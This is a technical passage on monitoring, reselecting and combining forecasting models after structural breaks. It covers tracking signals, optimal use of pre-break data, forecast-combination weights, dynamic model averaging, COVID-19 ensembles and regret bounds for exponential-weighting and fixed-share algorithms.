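Monitoring the gap solves both problems, though not perfectly. Larger shocks also make the gap noisier, so a threshold that suits calm periods will cause more false alarms in turbulent ones. Dividing each gap by a recent estimate of its standard deviation reduces this problem.

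In *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, Katz (2026) compared both kinds of monitoring with a fixed schedule on 47,982 monthly series from the M4 competition. The pool contained up to 12 forms of exponential smoothing. Each policy refitted the current form every month and searched for a new one after an alarm, or after eight months without a search.

The first detector was a tracking signal, a smoothed average of the model's signed errors divided by a smoothed average of their absolute values. A large ratio suggests that the forecasts are consistently too high or too low. This detector led to about nine searches per series, and the forecasts were no more accurate than with nine searches at fixed four-month intervals. It is prone to false alarms because, after a reset, the ratio stays at 1 or −1 until an error of the opposite sign arrives, so three errors with the same sign are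 enough for an alarm. If positive and negative errors are independent and equally likely, the first three errors after a reset have the same sign a quarter of the time, even when the series has not changed.

The second detector used the loss gap. Every six months, it compared the current form with all the others on the latest 12 months and raised an alarm if the best alternative was ahead by a wide margin. An alarm led to a new selection by AICc, which weighs the fit on the whole training window against the number of parameters. This policy beat a search every eight months at all five horizons tested, with almost the same number of searches. The improvement was less than 0.2% at 3 and 18 months, and Katz chose the alarm threshold on the same data.

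When the forecaster instead adopted the form that had performed best over the latest 12 months, the forecasts were slightly worse than the schedule's at three months, but 0.4% better at 18 months. An alarm can thus be useful even when the errors that triggered it are a poor guide to which form to adopt next. Too many alarms, however, could make the forecasts worse than never changing the form. With the lowest thresholds, the error was up to 3.4% higher than with a new selection every month, compared with 0.87% higher when the form never changed.

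These averages cover many series that may have had no abrupt change. In Katz's simulations of a sudden, lasting shift, reselecting the model every month beat even a sensitive detector. When the disturbance was an outlier or a short burst of noise, policies that rarely changed the model did best.

### When errors from before the break still help

*Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) describes a system that runs a change-point algorithm on the losses and restarts the loss history after a sudden deterioration. A restart leaves the forecaster with few past errors to use. The paper also warns that there may be too little data after a break to estimate a model, and that using only those data can give worse forecasts than ignoring the break.

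The same problem arises when estimating a loss gap. Suppose there are n gaps from after a break and m from before it (m is a number of errors here), all independent with standard deviation s. The expected gap changed by d at the break. An average of the new gaps has an expected squared error of s²/n. An average of all n + m gaps is less noisy, but the old ones bias it by dm/(n + m), so its expected squared error is

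s²/(n + m) + d²m²/(n + m)².

The old gaps reduce the error if this is less than s²/n. Moving the noise terms to one side gives d²m²/(n + m)² < s²m/[n(n + m)], which simplifies to

d² < s²(1/n + 1/m).

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the new and old averages. Old errors therefore help when the true change is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. For A and B, s is about 0.8 within each period, so with eight old gaps and four new ones, the old gaps help only if the change is smaller than about 0.5. The estimated change is 3.9, so the forecaster should discard them.

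The forecaster can also keep only some of the old errors. The best share of old errors in the average is s²/(2nd²), where s is the standard deviation of the errors, n is the number of new errors and d is the size of the change. If this formula gives 1 or more, it is best to keep all the old errors. With four new errors and a change of half a standard deviation, the best share is one half. Adding four old errors then lowers the expected squared error of the average from 0.25s² to 0.19s².

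But a more accurate estimate of the gap doesn't always lead to a better choice. In this example, suppose the expected gap rose from −0.25s to 0.25s. The old and new gaps cancel on average, so combining them identifies the better model only 50% of the time, compared with 69% for the new gaps alone. If the gap instead fell from 0.75s to 0.25s, the same model is better before and after the break, and including the old gaps raises the chance of choosing it from 69% to 92%. The squared error of the combined estimate is 0.19s² in both cases. An alarm on the loss gap suggests a reversal, which is when the old gaps harm the choice most.

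### The same tradeoff in fitting a model

In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) proved the analogous result for a model's parameters. They considered a regression whose coefficients change once and whose inputs are independent of the shocks at all dates. If the noise variance stays the same, the best share of pre-break data has the same form as s²/(2nd²), where d measures how much the change in coefficients alters the next forecast. The share is larger when the change is small or recent. It is also larger when the noise increases at the break, because the older observations are then more precise.

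They also ran simulations, in which they forecast one step ahead from 100 or 200 observations of a series that depends on its own last value and on one other variable. The table shows results for a break after observation 75 of 100. Each figure is the mean squared error relative to that of a model fitted to all 100 observations, so lower is better:

| Change | Post-break data, true date | Post-break data, estimated date | Average over many start dates |
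|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Small change in a coefficient | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Large change in a coefficient | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Noise four times as large | 1.17 | 1.21 | 1.04 |

Estimating the date of the change and discarding the earlier data worked far better than averaging forecasts from windows with different start dates when the change was large. Averaging did better when the change was small and its date was hard to estimate. When only the noise changed, discarding data raised the error by 21%, as theory would suggest, because the discarded observations were less noisy than the ones kept.

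Pesaran and Timmermann also used their formula to estimate the best amount of pre-break data. Using that amount did slightly worse than using only post-break data after both changes in a coefficient, even when they supplied the true break date. Old data is attractive when there are few observations after the break, but the formula requires the size of the change, which the forecaster has to estimate from those same few observations. The condition for the loss gap has the same weakness, because d is unknown there too.

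More than one break complicates the decision. If the coefficients keep moving in one direction, the oldest data are the least useful, but if the coefficients return to earlier values, old data become relevant again. Some forecasting systems therefore store old models to reuse when earlier conditions recur.

### Monitoring or averaging

In those simulations, 25 observations followed the latest break. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2010), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, studied the harder problem of forecasting just after a break. Standard break tests don't work there because they need a break-free stretch of data at the end of the sample. A forecaster can instead test every period, but repeated tests eventually give a false alarm. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in five years is 95%.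 Sequential monitoring methods raise the threshold to control this overall risk.

Eklund and colleagues combined monitoring for breaks with a gradual reset. After an alarm, the forecaster keeps using the model fitted to the full sample until there are enough new data to fit a second one. The second model's weight then rises from 0 to 100% in equal steps, for example by 10 percentage points each period. This limits the damage from a false alarm but slows the response to a real break.

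They compared this strategy with three that need no detector: a rolling training window, exponentially declining weights on older data, and an average of forecasts from many windows. They proved that, in a simple model of a series whose level changes at random dates, exponential weights have the lowest error, followed by the rolling window and then the average across windows. They found no clear ranking for breaks at fixed dates.

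In simulations, monitoring improved forecasts only slightly compared with using the full sample, though it did little harm when breaks were small. The other methods could do much better after large breaks, but the best one depended on the type of break and on the settings. Averaging over windows often improved the forecasts and rarely made them much worse. Eklund and colleagues then applied simple forecasting models to about 200 UK and US economic series. Averaging did best for the UK, where the series had relatively many breaks, and they recommend averaging as a default.

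Some evidence favours giving old data full weight even after a break. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, tested similar methods on US data as they stood at the time of each forecast, before later revisions. For inflation after a break in the early 1980s, the alternatives had errors 7.5% to 52.9% higher than a model fitted to the full history. The full history also did well for economic growth after the 2008 financial crisis, though its advantage was smaller. These are only two episodes, but they show that a real break does not by itself justify discarding old data.

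All these studies concern the data used to fit a model, where each extra parameter worsens the shortage of data after a break. Hännikäinen cites a rule of thumb that a model needs at least two to three observations per parameter. Choosing between two models requires only one estimate, their average gap in accuracy, so resetting the selection window is usually less drastic than resetting the training window. The forecaster can also reset the selection window and leave the training window unchanged.

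### Correcting the current model

When a model makes a sudden large error, the forecaster can also correct its forecasts instead of replacing it. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, use the sign and size of the first few errors to choose the correction. After one large error, they add a term that absorbs only that error, so the old trend and the next forecast stay much the same. If the error was an outlier, the next forecast should be accurate. The next error should be about as large as the first if the series has moved to a new level, and larger if the trend has changed. After two large errors with the same sign, they test whether a new level or a new trend can replace the two one-off terms.

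The method works quickly only for large changes. In simulations with 80 observations before the break, the first error was statistically significant more than 90% of the time when the trend changed by at least four standard deviations of the noise per period. The second error was significant that often when the trend changed by at least two standard deviations. Adding a new trend when nothing had changed made the forecasts slightly worse.

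Castle and colleagues then applied the method to UK consumer prices, starting in March 2021. Annual inflation rose from mid-2021 and peaked at over 9% in late 2022. They identified four changes in the trend of prices and made only seven large errors in forecasting one month ahead, typically two before each correction. After the third change, in spring 2022, the corrected model forecast the next 16 months with a typical error of about 0.5% of the price level. These forecasts included the peak in inflation and the start of its fall.

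This is impressive for such a simple model, but the researchers produced the forecasts after they knew how inflation had developed. They used a straight new trend for one change and a flattening one for the other three, and a forecaster at the time might have chosen differently. They also note that part of the predicted fall was automatic, since annual inflation drops when the previous year's large price rises leave the calculation. A companion paper, *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (2026), argues that unpredictable shocks explain some of the Bank's forecast failures, but that slow reactions also mattered.

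If prices jump and models A and B both forecast too low, the gap between their losses may barely change, and neither is a good choice until the forecaster corrects it. Like a refit, this correction can make a switch unnecessary, but the corrected model has no record of losses yet. The forecaster can add it to the pool as a new candidate, keep the original running, and compare the two as new errors arrive.

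## Weighting models by their recent errors

A forecaster who isn't sure that model B has become more accurate than model A can move part of the weight from A to B instead of all of it. This limits the loss if the apparent change was noise, and an average of the two can be more accurate than either. The right amount to move depends on the size of each model's errors and on how correlated the two models' errors are.

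### The best weights for two forecasts

Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The errors, e₁ and e₂, have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation of ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the error of the average is we₁ + (1 − w)e₂, which has variance

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight,

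w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and the variance at that weight is

V* = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

V* can't exceed the smaller of the two variances, because a weight of 0 or 1 gives back one of the original forecasts. If one model is better, V* equals that model's variance only when ρ equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. The worse model's best weight is then zero, and at higher correlations it is negative.

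An equally weighted average of two models' forecasts beats both models only if the two are similarly accurate. If their errors are uncorrelated, the worse model's error variance must be less than three times the better one's. This limit falls to 1.7 times at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.1 times at 0.9.

In 1969, Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reprints a year of their monthly results. The two forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their equal-weight average had 150, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The best fixed weights, known only in hindsight, would have been 0.48 and 0.52, and would have lowered the error only to 149.9, so almost all the gain came from simple averaging. Correcting each month's average for half of the previous month's error would have helped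 much more, reducing the mean squared error to 103.

### Estimating the weights

The forecaster has to estimate the weights from past errors. The simplest method leaves out the correlation and makes each model's weight proportional to 1 divided by its recent mean squared error. This matches the formula for w* when ρ is zero. For A and B, using the mean losses of the last four months gives B a weight of 4.25/(4.25 + 1.75), or 0.71, for month 13. Using all twelve months gives B a weight of 0.49, and discounting older losses by a factor of 0.9 per month gives 0.55.

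Window length matters less in weighting than in selection. If model A forecasts 100 and model B forecasts 110, selection gives 110 with the four-month window and 100 with the twelve-month window, while inverse-error weighting gives 107.1 and 104.9.

A second method takes the correlation into account by fitting a regression to the last W periods:

outcome = a + b₁ × forecast 1 + b₂ × forecast 2 + noise.

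The coefficients b₁ and b₂ are the weights. *Improved methods of combining forecasts* recommends including the constant a and not requiring the weights to sum to 1. This gave better forecasts of quarterly hog prices than forcing the weights to sum to 1. The constant corrects forecasts that are consistently too high or too low, but it is one more number to estimate.

Regression weights can become extreme when the forecasts are similar. Suppose the error variances are 1 and 1.44 and the correlation is 0.95. The best weights are then 1.875 and −0.875, which reduce the variance from 1 to 0.88. If the correlation later falls to 0.85, the same weights raise the variance to 1.27. Many forecasters therefore require weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. In this example, that would put all the weight on the first model, which gives up the reduction to 0.88 but avoids the increase to 1.27.

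### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Using a weight w instead of the variance-minimizing weight w* adds (w − w*)²D to the variance of the average's error, where D is the variance of e₁ − e₂. The difference between w and w* is fixed for equal weights, while for estimated weights it is random and shrinks as more forecast errors are observed.

Take two models with error variances of 100 and 140 and a covariance of 60 between their errors, which is a correlation of about 0.5. Then D is 120, the best weight on the first model is 0.67, and V* is 86.7. Equal weights give a variance of 90. If the errors are independent over time and normally distributed, a regression whose weights add up to 1 has an expected squared error of V* + V*/(W − 2). The table compares this with inverse-error weights, whose figures are approximate:

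| Past errors, W | Regression weights | Inverse-error weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 108 | 91 | 90 |
| 12 | 95 | 89 | 90 |
| 28 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| 60 | 88 | 88 | 90 |
| 120 | 87 | 88 | 90 |

With a year of monthly errors, regression weights do better than always using the first model but worse than equal weights. They need 28 months of errors to match equal weights. Inverse-error weights tend toward 0.58 instead of the correct 0.67, but they vary so much less than regression weights that they do better until the record is long.

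If q is the worse model's variance divided by the better one's, regression weights beat equal weights when

W > 2 + 4q(1 − ρ²)/(q − 1)².

If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, estimated weights need 332 past errors to match the accuracy of equal weights when the worse model's error variance is 10% higher, 92 when it is 20% higher and only eight when it is twice as high. Adding models makes the weights harder to estimate. With m models and W past errors, estimation error raises the variance of the combined forecast's error by a fraction (m − 1)/(W − m), which is 18% for ten models and 60 errors.

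All this assumes that the variances and the correlation stay the same. If they change, a long window has the same drawback as it does in model selection.

### Evidence from seven countries

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and across countries, and on average less accurate than a simple autoregression. Combinations often beat the autoregression, and the most successful ones, such as the equal-weight average, were the least sensitive to the models' recent performance. Stock and Watson found this hard to explain with a theory that assumes a stationary environment.

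Slowly changing weights did well too. Weigt and Wilfling (2018), in *An approach to increasing forecast-combination accuracy through VAR error modeling*, reproduce some of the results by country. The table shows mean squared errors for GDP growth over two quarters, from 1981 to 1998, relative to the autoregression. The last three columns use weights that change over time, at speeds set by a parameter:

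| Country | Equal weights | Slow (0.1) | Medium (0.2) | Fast (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Germany | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Italy | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Japan | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| UK | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| US | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.04 |

Changing weights improved forecasts a lot in Italy and Japan but did worse than equal weights in the UK and the US. Over all 39 combinations of country, output measure and horizon, the slow and medium weights had lower average losses than equal weights, and the fast weights had higher ones. The case for equal weights here is therefore their reliability, since they beat the autoregression in all six countries in the table, while the fast weights did worse than it in two.

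Weigt and Wilfling predicted each model's next error from the recent errors of all the models, then corrected its forecast accordingly before averaging the forecasts. With standard settings and coefficients that could change over time, this reduced the average loss of the equal-weight combination by 5.1%, though it helped in only 21 of the 39 cases. With constant coefficients, the loss rose by 3.9%.

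### Explanations of the puzzle

Equal weights often beat estimated ones, a finding economists call the "forecast combination puzzle", but there are exceptions. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the simple average.

The most common explanation is estimation error, as in the numerical case above. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits it to Smith and Wallis, who showed in 2009 that a simple average can outperform estimated weights when the best weights are close to equal. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), equal weights are optimal when all the models have the same error variance and every pair of errors has the same correlation. The review also describes a later argument by Claeskens and co-authors, who treat the weights as random. An average of unbiased forecasts can then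 be biased, because the estimated weights may be correlated with the forecasts they multiply.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds a statistical reason. When two combinations differ only in their weights, variability in the underlying models can easily hide even large differences due to the weights. A test that finds no benefit from estimating weights is therefore weak evidence that estimating them doesn't help.

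Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish two aims. Combining for adaptation means trying to match the best single model without knowing which it is, while combining for improvement means trying to beat every model. A method designed for one aim can do badly at the other. For example, if one model is far better than the rest, the forecaster only needs to find it, and estimating a full set of regression weights adds error for little benefit. If several models are equally good but make different mistakes, a method that searches for the single best one loses the gain from averaging.

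### Dynamic model averaging

The weights so far depend on average past losses. Dynamic model averaging (DMA) instead gives each model a probability of being the right one at present, and uses the probabilities as weights. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, introduced it in 2010. It requires each model to forecast a full probability distribution, and works as follows:

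1. Give each of the K models a probability of 1/K.
2. Before each forecast, raise every probability to the power α, a "forgetting factor" slightly below 1, then rescale the results to add up to 1.
3. Average the models' forecasts, using these probabilities as weights.
4. When the outcome arrives, multiply each probability by the density that the model's forecast distribution had at that outcome, and rescale again.
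5. Update each model's coefficients and return to step 2.

In step 2, Raftery and colleagues also add a tiny constant so that no probability reaches zero. The coefficients have a separate forgetting factor, λ, which gives data from i periods ago a weight of λⁱ.

Suppose two models have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and α is 0.99. Forgetting changes them to 0.898 and 0.102. Both models forecast normal distributions with a standard deviation of 2, and their errors are 3 and 1. The second model's density at the outcome is 2.7 times the first's, so its probability rises to 0.24.

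Without the tiny constant, the logarithm of the ratio of two models' probabilities is a discounted sum of their past differences in log density. A steady lead of 0.1 per period raises this logarithm to about 0.1/(1 − α), which is 10 (odds of about 22,000 to 1) when α is 0.99 and 2 (about 7 to 1) when α is 0.95. The forgetting factor therefore controls both how strongly DMA favours the leading model and how quickly it discounts past performance. When α is 1, the odds can grow without limit, and DMA eventually puts almost all the weight on one model. Inverse-error weights don't concentrate in this way, because the ratio of two mean squared errors settles at a fixed value.

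Raftery and colleagues tested DMA on a mill that rolls metal strips to a target thickness. The mill took a measurement every 4 cm, but the thickness of the rolled strip became known only 24 measurements later. The pool contained either three established models or 17 models with different combinations of inputs, and both forgetting factors were 0.99. The table shows mean squared errors in square microns:

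| Method | Measurements 26–200 | Measurements 201–19,058 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 243.6 | 26.2 |
| Model 2 | 345.5 | 26.8 |
| Model 3 | 77.5 | 20.7 |
| DMA, 3 models | 76.1 | 20.7 |
| DMA, 17 models | 68.9 | 20.6 |

With 17 models, DMA's error was 11% lower than the best established model's in the unstable early period, and about the same afterwards. Raftery and colleagues suggest that DMA did better early on by favouring simple models until there were enough data to estimate complex ones. The 11% is a rough figure because the early period covers only 175 measurements from one strip. The evidence that adding 14 models to the pool did no harm is more convincing because it covers the next 18,858 measurements.

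Koop and Korobilis (2011), in *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging*, applied DMA to a much larger pool. They used every combination of 14 predictors of US inflation, which makes 16,384 models, and evaluated the forecasts from 1970 to 2008. In quarterly data, a forgetting factor of 0.99 gives performance five years ago about 80% of the weight of the latest quarter's, and 0.95 gives it about 35%. These are the mean squared errors for one measure of inflation, the GDP deflator:

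| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA, α = λ = 0.99 | 14.60 | 18.60 | 25.42 |
| DMA, α = λ = 0.95 | 14.96 | 17.06 | 21.38 |
| Most probable model only, α = λ = 0.95 | 13.80 | 15.24 | 22.09 |
| No forgetting, α = λ = 1 | 15.60 | 20.20 | 29.99 |
| Regression on all predictors, last 40 quarters | 16.65 | 18.68 | 23.63 |
| Random walk | 19.00 | 28.96 | 53.30 |

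Forgetting helped at every horizon, and most at eight quarters, where error was 29% lower with the 0.95 setting than without forgetting. Rapid adaptation probably worked because good predictors stayed useful for years. At short horizons, the Treasury bill rate was a good predictor in the 1970s, and a survey of expected inflation was the main one after the mid-1980s. But Koop and Korobilis did not compare DMA with an equal-weight average of the same models, so their results don't show whether it overcomes the combination puzzle.

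The best forgetting factor depends on the data. In tests in *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025), extremely low factors did well on two rapidly changing datasets, where DMA was about as accurate as an online learning algorithm. On three other datasets, online learning algorithms did better than DMA whichever factor it used.

### Trained and equal weights in epidemic forecasting

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected and combined weekly forecasts from many research teams. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether the Hub should give more weight to teams with better records. The forecasts covered cases and deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead. Each forecast was a set of quantiles, such as the value that the outcome had a 90% chance of staying below. The researchers measured accuracy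 with a loss based on how far the quantiles were from the outcome.

The trained ensemble combined forecasts from the ten teams with the lowest average loss over the previous 12 weeks, relative to that of a baseline that projected the latest value forward. Each team's weight was proportional to exp(−θs), where s is its relative loss. Every week, θ was chosen to be the value that would have worked best over the same 12 weeks. A θ of zero gives equal weights, while a θ of 5 gives a team with a relative loss of 0.8 about 2.7 times the weight of a team at 1.0.

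They combined the forecasts by a weighted median, the value with half the total weight on either side. With equal weights, the median was usually better than the mean, because teams occasionally submitted forecasts that were wildly wrong. In February 2021, for example, a temporary spike in Ohio's reported deaths led some models to produce extreme forecasts.

Trained weights did better than equal weights for both cases and deaths while the researchers were developing the method. They then fixed its settings and tested it on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Trained weights still did better for deaths but worse for cases.

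For deaths, a few teams were consistently good, and the trained ensemble beat the equal-weight median in nearly every week. For cases, the best model kept changing. Only one model predicted rapid growth when the Delta wave began in July 2021, and at first it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within weeks it had the worst score. Much the same happened to another model during the Omicron wave in January 2022. In both waves, the trained ensemble gave the model more weight just as that model's forecasts were getting worse.

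Ray and colleagues also calculated the weights that would have been best each week in hindsight. These were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, so even knowing the best past weights exactly would have been little help in choosing the next ones. They think the most promising remedy is to let the weights depend on conditions such as the recent trend in cases, much as Giacomini and White's rule does when choosing between two models.

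In Europe, trained weights did worse for both cases and deaths, perhaps for a different reason. About half of the models covered only a few countries, so limiting the ensemble to the ten best left many countries with few forecasts.

The US Hub adopted trained weights for deaths in November 2021. For cases and hospital admissions, it used an equal-weight median. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025) describes this median as stable over time, though not always the most accurate on individual dates.

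### Shrinking towards equal weights

Adaptive weights pay when some models are much better than others and stay better for longer than it takes to estimate the weights. The COVID-19 forecasts of deaths met this condition, and the forecasts of cases didn't. When the forecaster can't tell whether it holds, a compromise is to move only part of the way from equal weights to the estimated ones:

shrunk weight = equal weight + k × (estimated weight − equal weight),

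with k between 0 and 1. The best k is g/(g + v), where g is the squared distance between the truly best weight and the equal one, and v is the sampling variance of the estimated weight. In the numerical case above, with 12 past errors, the best k is 0.28. The expected squared error is then 89, compared with 95 for the full regression weights and 90 for equal weights. With 60 errors the best k rises to 0.69.

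The forecaster doesn't know g, but k doesn't have to be exact. In the same case with 12 errors, any k up to about 0.55 beats equal weights. For A and B, a k of 0.5 would reduce B's four-month weight from 0.71 to 0.60.

A cap on the largest weight has a similar effect. In January 2022, Ray and colleagues recalculated the trained ensemble with caps from 0.1, which makes the ten weights equal, to 1, which is the same as no cap. For cases, caps of 0.2 to 0.3 greatly improved the forecasts, mostly near the peaks of waves. For deaths, caps of 0.3 or more made little difference, because the trained ensemble rarely gave one model a large weight. A cap of 0.1 was too strict for both. The Hub then adopted a cap of 0.3. The researchers caution, however, that they tested the caps on past data that had already revealed the problem.

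DMA shrinks the model probabilities slightly towards equality before every forecast by raising them to a power below 1. Qian and colleagues use the data to set the amount of shrinkage. They add the equal-weight average to the pool as another candidate and weight it by its past errors, so it gains weight if it keeps forecasting better than the estimated weights. In their simulations and tests on real data, this avoided most of the loss of accuracy from estimation error.

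## Online weighting algorithms and what they guarantee

The weight formulas in the previous section assume that forecast errors have stable variances and correlations. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning, assumes nothing about how the data arise. The outcomes could come from a stable process, a shifting one, or an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and tries to defeat it. The "experts" are the candidate models, which the forecaster can treat as black boxes.

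No method can guarantee accurate forecasts under such conditions, so researchers bound regret instead. Regret is the forecaster's cumulative loss minus that of a comparator, usually the best single model in hindsight. Over the twelve months, the better of A and B is A, with a total loss of 27, so a forecaster with a total loss of 30 would have a regret of 3.

### Exponential weighting

The basic algorithm, exponential weighting (also called Hedge), gives each model a weight proportional to exp(−ηL), where L is the model's cumulative loss so far and η is the learning rate. A learning rate of zero gives equal weights, and a very high one puts nearly all the weight on the model with the lowest cumulative loss, a rule known as follow-the-leader. If the loss is minus the logarithm of a model's forecast density and η is 1, exponential weighting is the same as dynamic model averaging without forgetting.

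With a learning rate of 0.5 and equal starting weights, each point of difference in cumulative loss multiplies the ratio of two weights by e^0.5, or 1.65. A's cumulative loss is 27 and B's is 28, so B's weight for month 13 is 1/(1 + 1.65), or 0.38.

To prove the regret bound, let N be the number of models, T the number of periods and M the largest possible loss in one period. Let Z be the average of exp(−ηL) over the N models. Z starts at 1.

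1. Each period multiplies Z by the weighted average of exp(−ηℓ), where ℓ is a model's loss in that period.
2. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, this factor is at most exp(−ηa + η²M²/8), where a is the weighted average of the models' losses.
3. After T periods, Z is therefore at most exp(−ηS + η²M²T/8), where S is the sum of these weighted averages.
4. Z is also at least exp(−ηL*)/N, where L* is the best model's cumulative loss, because that model supplies one of the N terms in the average.

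Combining the last two steps and taking logarithms gives

S − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηM²T/8.

For squared error and other convex losses, the loss of an averaged forecast is never higher than the average of the models' losses. The forecaster's cumulative loss is therefore at most S, and the right-hand side bounds the regret.

The first term is large when the learning rate is low, because the weights move slowly towards the best model. The second is large when the rate is high, because the weights overreact to single losses. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) gives the best rate as √(8 ln N/T)/M, which keeps the regret to at most M√(T ln N/2). This bound grows with the square root of T, so the bound on regret per period shrinks. With ten models, the regret per period is at most 0.11M after 100 periods and 0.03M after 1,000.

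### Why squared error allows a better bound

The second term disappears for squared error if the losses are bounded and the learning rate is low enough. As a function of the error e, exp(−ηe²) is concave wherever e² is at most 1/(2η). With η = 1/(2M), this covers every possible error. Concavity means that the factor in step 1 is at most exp(−η × the loss of the averaged forecast), with nothing to add. The regret is then at most

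(ln N)/η = 2M ln N,

which doesn't depend on T. For ten models that is 4.6M, whether the forecaster continues for 100 periods or a million.

This works because the squared error of an averaged forecast equals the weighted average of the models' squared errors minus the weighted variance of their forecasts. Uncertain weights increase the loss most when the models disagree, which is also when averaging reduces it most. A similar result holds for the logarithmic loss, for which Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues (2016) give a regret bound of ln N for any number of periods.

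The bounds can be very loose. If the losses of A and B cannot exceed 5, the better bound requires a learning rate of at most 0.1 and limits the regret to 6.9. At a rate of 0.5, only the general bound applies, and it limits the regret to 20. The actual regret over the twelve months is at most 1.3.

### Old advantages after a change

Although the regret is only 1.3, the weights respond slowly when B becomes the better model. By the end of month 8, A's cumulative loss is 11 points lower than B's, so B's weight is only 0.004. The weights will not be equal again until B has made up all 11 points, and by the end of month 12 it has made up 10. If A's loss had been one point lower every month for ten years, B's would have to be one point lower every month for another ten years before the weights were equal.

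The algorithm meets its guarantee because it does almost as well as A over the whole year. But the guarantee is relative to the best single model, which is a weak benchmark here. Using A for eight months and then B would have given a total loss of 17, far below the best single model's 27.

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, therefore compare the forecaster with the best sequence of models that switches only a limited number of times. Their fixed-share algorithm adds one step to exponential weighting:

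1. Multiply each weight by exp(−ηℓ) and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Take a share α of every weight and divide the total equally among all N models, so that a weight v becomes (1 − α)v + α/N.

*Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) uses this form. In the original form, set out in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019), each model gives its share only to the others. With two models, a 5% share in the original form has the same effect as a 10% share divided equally. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) describes the two extremes. A share of 0 redistributes no weight, which gives an ordinary Bayesian average for logarithmic loss, and a share of 1 keeps the weights fixed.

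The table shows the weight on B with a learning rate of 0.5 and a 10% share:

| Weight on B for month | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Fixed share | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Fixed share never lets B's weight fall below 0.05. However long A has had lower losses, the weights become equal by the time B's losses have been lower by a total of 6 over an unbroken run of months. The drawback is that B keeps some weight while A is better. Over the first eight months, the weighted average of the two models' losses adds up to 12.5 with fixed share and 11.8 with plain exponential weighting. Over the last four months, the totals are 12.5 and 16.5 respectively.

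### The bound for sequences with switches

One way to compete with sequences of models would be to apply exponential weighting with every possible sequence as an expert. Two models and 120 months give 2¹²⁰ sequences, far too many to weight individually. Fixed share produces exactly the same forecasts while storing one weight per model. The equivalent starting weight for a sequence is 1/N for its first model, multiplied by α/N for every switch and by slightly more than 1 − α for every period without one.

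In the earlier proof, ln N came from a starting weight of 1/N. Replacing it with the starting weight of a sequence with m switches gives the bound that Devaine, Gaillard and colleagues (2012), in *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts*, prove for this algorithm:

regret ≤ [(m + 1) ln N + m ln(1/α) + (T − m − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))]/η + ηM²T/8.

For squared error with η = 1/(2M), the last term is again zero. With the best share, about m/T, the regret grows roughly as m ln(T/m), as *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) notes. Herbster and Warmuth also give a variant for bounded losses, where the extra loss depends on how well the best sequence did and not on the length of the series.

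For ten models, 1,000 periods and five switches, fixed share's squared-error bound for competing with the best sequence of models is about 91M, compared with 4.6M for competing with the best single model. On the bounds alone, fixed share is worthwhile if the best sequence's total loss is at least 86M lower than the best single model's. Small or short-lived gains from switching will not meet that condition.

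A forecaster rarely knows the number of switches in advance. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) proposes a share of 1/t in period t. In the example with five switches, this makes the bound about 20% higher than with the best fixed share. But the share becomes small in a long series, so B would again need a long run of good forecasts to recover.

### Guarantees for every interval

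Another approach is to require low regret on every interval of time, including each month, quarter and year. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, 2014) describes two ways to construct an algorithm that does this. One adds virtual models that stay inactive until some later date, and the other keeps restarting an existing algorithm and combines the forecasts from all the restarts. Both methods produce the fixed share algorithm.

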